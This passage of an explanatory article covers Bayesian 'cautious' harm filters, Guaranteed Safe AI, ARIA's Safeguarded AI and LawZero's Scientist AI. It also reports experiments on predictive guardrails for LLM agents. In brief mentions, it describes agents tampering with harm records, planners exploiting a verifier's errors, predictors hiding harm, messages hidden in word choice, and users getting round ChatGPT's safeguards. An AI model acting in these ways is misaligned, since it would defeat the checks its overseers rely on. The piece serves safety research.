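But if the ice is in fact about to break, the risk is 90 per cent. Bengio and colleagues compare the hypotheses to a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory. An average lets the majority outvote that member. Always following the most pessimistic member would be safe but would block almost every action, because almost any action is disastrous under some far-fetched theory. Their filter therefore follows the most pessimistic hypothesis that is still plausible, and the results depend on the definition of "plausible".

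### The bound for independent data

The paper's simpler result makes three assumptions:

- The observations are independent draws from one unchanging distribution.
- The hypotheses are all different, and they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, even if the list never ends.
- The true hypothesis is on the list, with a prior above zero.

Under these assumptions, the posterior probability of the true hypothesis approaches one as data accumulate. The filter then picks a cautious hypothesis, the one with the largest product of posterior probability and harm probability.

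Write w for a posterior and h for a harm probability, with T for the true hypothesis and C for the cautious one. Then

w_T h_C ≥ w_C h_C ≥ w_T h_T.

The left-hand inequality holds because the true hypothesis has the highest posterior, and the right-hand one because C has the largest product. Dividing by w_T gives h_C ≥ h_T, so the cautious estimate is at least as high as the true risk.

For the pond, the products are 0.0009, 0.0045 and 0.009. The filter picks "about to break" and estimates the risk at 90 per cent. The robot's owner can't tell whether the bound applies yet, because the theorem doesn't give the number of observations needed.

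### The bound for dependent data

An agent's actions affect what it observes next, so its observations are rarely independent. The true hypothesis may then never come to dominate, but its posterior is unlikely to fall very far below its prior. Bengio and colleagues prove that, for any δ between 0 and 1, the posterior of the true hypothesis never falls below δ times its prior, with probability at least 1 − δ.

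The proof uses the fact that the reciprocal of that posterior does not rise on average as evidence arrives. The paper compares this reciprocal to a share price. If the price had more than a δ chance of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value, an investor could profit on average by buying the share and waiting to sell at that level. This is impossible because the price does not rise on average.

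To use this result, the filter ranks the hypotheses from most to least probable. It keeps a hypothesis if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the total for that hypothesis and all those ranked above it. The estimate is the highest harm probability among the hypotheses it keeps. If

α < δ × (prior of the true hypothesis),

then with probability at least 1 − δ the estimate is never below the true harm probability, for any action at any step. This version drops the assumptions that the data are independent and that the hypotheses are all different. It still requires a list that can be numbered and a true hypothesis with a prior above zero.

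In the pond example, the filter always keeps "thick". It keeps "thin patches" if α is at most 0.09/0.99, or about 0.091, and "about to break" if α is at most 0.01. The estimate is therefore 5 per cent when α = 0.05 and 90 per cent when α = 0.005. Because the priors are 1/3, the guarantee holds with a probability of about 85 per cent when α = 0.05 and 98.5 per cent when α = 0.005.

### Misses against false blocks

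Suppose the robot meets 100 ponds that all give the same drill reading, and the posteriors are accurate. Then 90 ponds have thick ice, nine have thin patches and one is about to break. If the owner accepts a risk of up to 2 per cent, crossing is allowed at 90 ponds and forbidden at the other 10. If the owner accepts up to 10 per cent, crossing is forbidden only at the pond that is about to break.

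| Estimate | Limit of 2% | Limit of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Average (1.4%) | crosses all: 10 misses | crosses all: 1 miss |
| Cautious, α = 0.05 (5%) | crosses none: 90 false blocks | crosses all: 1 miss |
| Cautious, α = 0.005 (90%) | crosses none: 90 false blocks | crosses none: 99 false blocks |

No choice of α avoids both kinds of error, because the ponds look identical to the robot. More evidence can help. If the robot drills a second hole and gets the same reading, the posteriors become about 0.99, 0.0099 and 0.0001. With α = 0.05 the filter keeps only "thick" and estimates the risk at 0.1 per cent. With α = 0.005 it still keeps "thin patches" but drops the third hypothesis, so its estimate falls from 90 to 5 per cent.

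### When the truth is not on the list

The bound depends on the true hypothesis having a prior above zero. A hypothesis that starts at zero stays there whatever the evidence, because updating multiplies the prior. If a warm spring is melting the ice from below and no hypothesis allows for springs, even the most cautious estimate of the risk may be too low.

More data may not reveal that the true hypothesis is missing. Bengio and colleagues give an example that amounts to tossing a fair coin when the only hypotheses are that it favours heads and that it favours tails, by equal amounts. The posterior never settles, but keeps swinging between near certainty in one wrong hypothesis and near certainty in the other.

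If the true hypothesis has a prior probability of only one in a million, a 95 per cent guarantee requires α to be below 0.00000005. The filter must then keep almost every hypothesis, including many that predict disaster, so it will block nearly every action.

Some hypotheses also make identical predictions until it is too late to prevent harm. One might define harm as "someone was hurt" and another as "the system recorded that someone was hurt". No data can separate the two while the records are accurate, but an agent could avoid harm under the second definition by tampering with the records. With a small enough α, the filter is likely to keep both definitions. If the first definition also counts tampering as harm, the filter can block the agent's initial attempt to tamper.

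### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these filters in a simulated gambling game. The planner repeatedly chooses one of ten arms, each of which has some of ten possible features. A hidden list determines which features add to the reward. An arm's average reward is the number of those features it has, and random noise raises or lowers each reward. The planner favours arms that it predicts will give high rewards.

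If a payment exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the game ends, so the most profitable arms are the most dangerous. Each feature either pays or doesn't, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 hypotheses, all with the same prior. A game lasts up to 25 steps, and the researchers ran 10,000 games for each setting.

The experiment compared the two cautious filters with one that used the average risk and one that used the true risk, which would not normally be available. Each filter blocked any arm whose estimated risk exceeded a limit, and the game ended if it blocked all ten arms.

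| Filter | Result |
|---|---|
| True risk | Almost no explosions with a low limit, many with a limit of 10% |
| Average risk | No explosions with a low limit, many with a higher one; usually less reward than with the true risk |
| Cautious, α near 0 | Few explosions, but little reward because it blocked almost everything |
| Cautious, α near 1 | Frequent explosions because it blocked little |
| Cautious, middling α | Similar to the average, sometimes better and sometimes worse |
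| Cautious, rule for independent data | About as restrictive as α near 0 |

A 10 per cent limit on the risk of each step was unsafe even when the risk was known perfectly, because 25 steps at that risk give a 93 per cent chance of an explosion.

The experiment provides little evidence that the cautious estimate improves on the average. With priors of 1/1,024, the theorem gives a 95 per cent guarantee only when α is below about 0.00005, where the filter blocks almost everything. At larger values of α, the estimate was still at or above the true risk far more often than the theorem guarantees, but mainly for the less dangerous arms. When α was large, the filter usually underestimated the risk of arms with a 50 per cent chance of exploding.

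The game was also designed to meet the main assumption, since the true hypothesis was always among the 1,024. It therefore does not test what happens when the true hypothesis is missing from the list.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

The Bayesian filter is one version of a broader proposal. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a position paper whose authors include Bengio, argue that developers of powerful AI should have to provide a quantitative safety guarantee. The guarantee would come from three components:

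- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world
- a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which checks that the AI meets the specification according to the world model

In the Bayesian filter, the weighted hypotheses serve as the world model, the definition of harm as the specification, and the comparison of estimated risk with the limit as the verifier. Dalrymple and colleagues also allow stronger guarantees, such as a proof covering every input, and weaker ones, such as an estimate that becomes reliable only with enough computing time.

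Dalrymple and colleagues argue for guarantees because tests can miss serious faults. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways round its safeguards within a day of its release. Test results can also go out of date. A self-driving car may pass a million miles of testing, then become less safe once other drivers get used to it and drive more aggressively. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later cut the failure rate to under 0.4 per cent per decade.

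The comparison to bridge engineering supports using theory, but engineers had a good theory of how bridges carry loads. Critics doubt that anyone can develop a comparable theory for everything a general-purpose AI might affect.

### The dispute over the world model

Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that physics, chemistry and biology lack the complete sets of rules needed to prove such guarantees. Even with those rules, a verifier would need accurate data about the starting conditions. Dickson gives the example of the Perseverance Mars lander, whose guarantee covered errors in the onboard software but not the landing itself.

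Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model can be vague as long as it is never wrong. For example, a model may predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. A monitor can compare the model's predictions with events as they happen and switch to a fallback if they don't match.

Dickson argues that predicting how dangerous a virus is would require simulating a whole human body. Ammann responds that a filter on DNA synthesis could check whether any protein from the virus can help it enter a human cell. Such a filter would not need to predict the course of a disease, though it would also block some useful gene therapies. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says biological proofs would require something "like a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

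A commenter on Ammann's post calls it "risible" to claim that useful models of this kind are feasible, and adds that monitoring would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. The second point is mistaken, because the guarantee depends on the model and monitoring can reveal when the model fails. Arguments alone cannot settle the harder question of whether anyone can build models that are both sound and informative.

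The objection is most convincing where people are involved. In another comment on the post, a reader asks how anyone could model human psychology soundly, or specify that an AI must not exploit it. Ammann's approach limits what the AI can communicate. If a verifier accepts an answer only when it is provably the only correct one, the AI can either give that answer or decline, so it cannot hide a message in its choice of words. But few tasks have a single provable answer, and the reader asks what share of valuable work would qualify.

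Ammann concedes that the approach does not suit chatbots or problems that depend on what particular individuals do. It is better suited to well-understood systems such as electrical grids and supply chains. This narrower scope makes the proposal more credible, but it excludes many of the tasks that companies now give to language-model agents.

### Defining harm and computing the risk

Critics also argue that nobody can define harm precisely enough. Ammann replies that a specification need not capture all human values. It can list the states that a particular system must avoid, or require only that a backup controller can always recover, as in the Simplex designs for aircraft. People can also read and criticise an explicit specification.

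Bengio and colleagues suggest treating the definition of harm as uncertain too. If a bank tells its agent never to harm a customer financially, "harm" might mean any loss, or only losses the customer did not agree to. A cautious filter would block an action that is too risky under either interpretation. This protects against choosing the wrong interpretation, but only if the filter considers the right one, and each added interpretation may make it block more of the agent's useful work.

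The amount of computation required is a further obstacle. Ten yes-or-no features give 1,024 hypotheses, but 50 give about 10¹⁵, and a realistic model of the world would need far more. In *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, Young reports a proof that even simplified versions of the problem of an AI verifying the meaning of its own outputs are NP-complete. No known method solves every large problem of this type in a practical amount of time. The proof concerns the worst case, so it does not rule out fast checks for particular systems.

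Bengio and colleagues propose training a neural network to estimate the posteriors, which would make each check fast. But the network would make errors, and the paper leaves open how to prevent the planner from learning to exploit them, a problem that also arises with learned requirements. It also leaves open how to find the cautious hypothesis quickly and how to limit false blocks.

### From theory to working systems

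Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up the Safeguarded AI programme, originally under David Dalrymple, to develop this approach. ARIA had planned to fund a dedicated team to develop the machine-learning tools for a general-purpose version, but explained in November 2025 that it had stopped selecting that team because it expected ordinary progress in AI to supply many of the tools soon (ARIA, 2025). The programme, which Ammann now directs, moved towards software for modelling and verification. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists cybersecurity and microelectronics as likely first applications.

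This partly answers the objection that AI will not help soon enough. However, Dickson had already accepted that AI would help find proofs, and argued that modelling the world and specifying what is safe are harder problems.

Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, in June 2025 with $40 million from donors, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026). LawZero aims to build a "Scientist AI" that predicts events without pursuing goals, and to use it as a filter on other companies' models. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the theory. The predictor would learn from records that distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", and its training would never reward it for the effects of its answers.

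Its filter would compare the risk of acting with the risk of doing nothing. If the chance of harm is 1 per cent when the system withholds an answer and 5 per cent when it gives one, answering raises the odds of harm from 1:99 to 1:19, a factor of about 5.2. The system withholds the answer if the logarithm of this factor exceeds a threshold.

The paper's main theorem concerns the predictor itself, which might learn to hide harm. It states that

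P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R.

The paper groups possible predictors by how well they fit the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C limits how much training can increase that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the probability would be at most one in 10,000. The paper argues that both numbers should be small, but its theorem does not give their values.

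The theorem does not cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. It also measures safety against the ideal posterior, so a danger that the data do not reveal can still cause harm. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the argument as a formal case resting on assumptions and proposes experiments to test them, but it reports no trial of the filter.

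Researchers have tested simpler filters that use one learned world model instead of many weighted hypotheses. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, had a language model predict the consequences of each proposed action and blocked those it considered too risky. They used office tasks, scored from 0 to 100 for safety and completion, and simulated household tasks, for which they measured the share completed with confirmed safety. Each entry gives the result without the filter, then with it:

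| Planner | Office: safety | Office: completion | Household: safe success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8; 85.1 | 83.6; 82.4 | 23.0%; 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5; 72.2 | 88.1; 88.2 | 20.4%; 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4; 74.5 | 85.7; 77.3 | 28.3%; 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5; 78.3 | 89.8; 85.2 | 27.5%; 26.0% |

The filter improved safety on office tasks for all four planners but raised safe success on household tasks for only one. It also made the agents process about 6.3 times as much text on office tasks and 3.2 times as much on household tasks. In separate tests on recorded runs, several models missed many more risks when they had to predict beyond the next action. Their overall accuracy could still be high because most actions were harmless.

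Zhao and colleagues then replaced the predictions with irrelevant text. With Qwen3.5-27B on office tasks, the safety score rose by a further 3.5 points and completion fell by 10.5. When they reversed the predictions, safety reached 90.1 but completion fell to 13.7. An agent that gets little done has few chances to break a rule, so a higher safety score does not show that the predictions were good.

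Accurate predictions did not solve the problem either. The researchers ran each proposed action in an isolated copy of the environment and gave the filter the real result. Qwen3.5-27B scored 84.7 for safety, about the same as with the learned predictions, and 78.3 for completion. The check covered only the immediate effect of each action, and the agent still broke rules later in the task.
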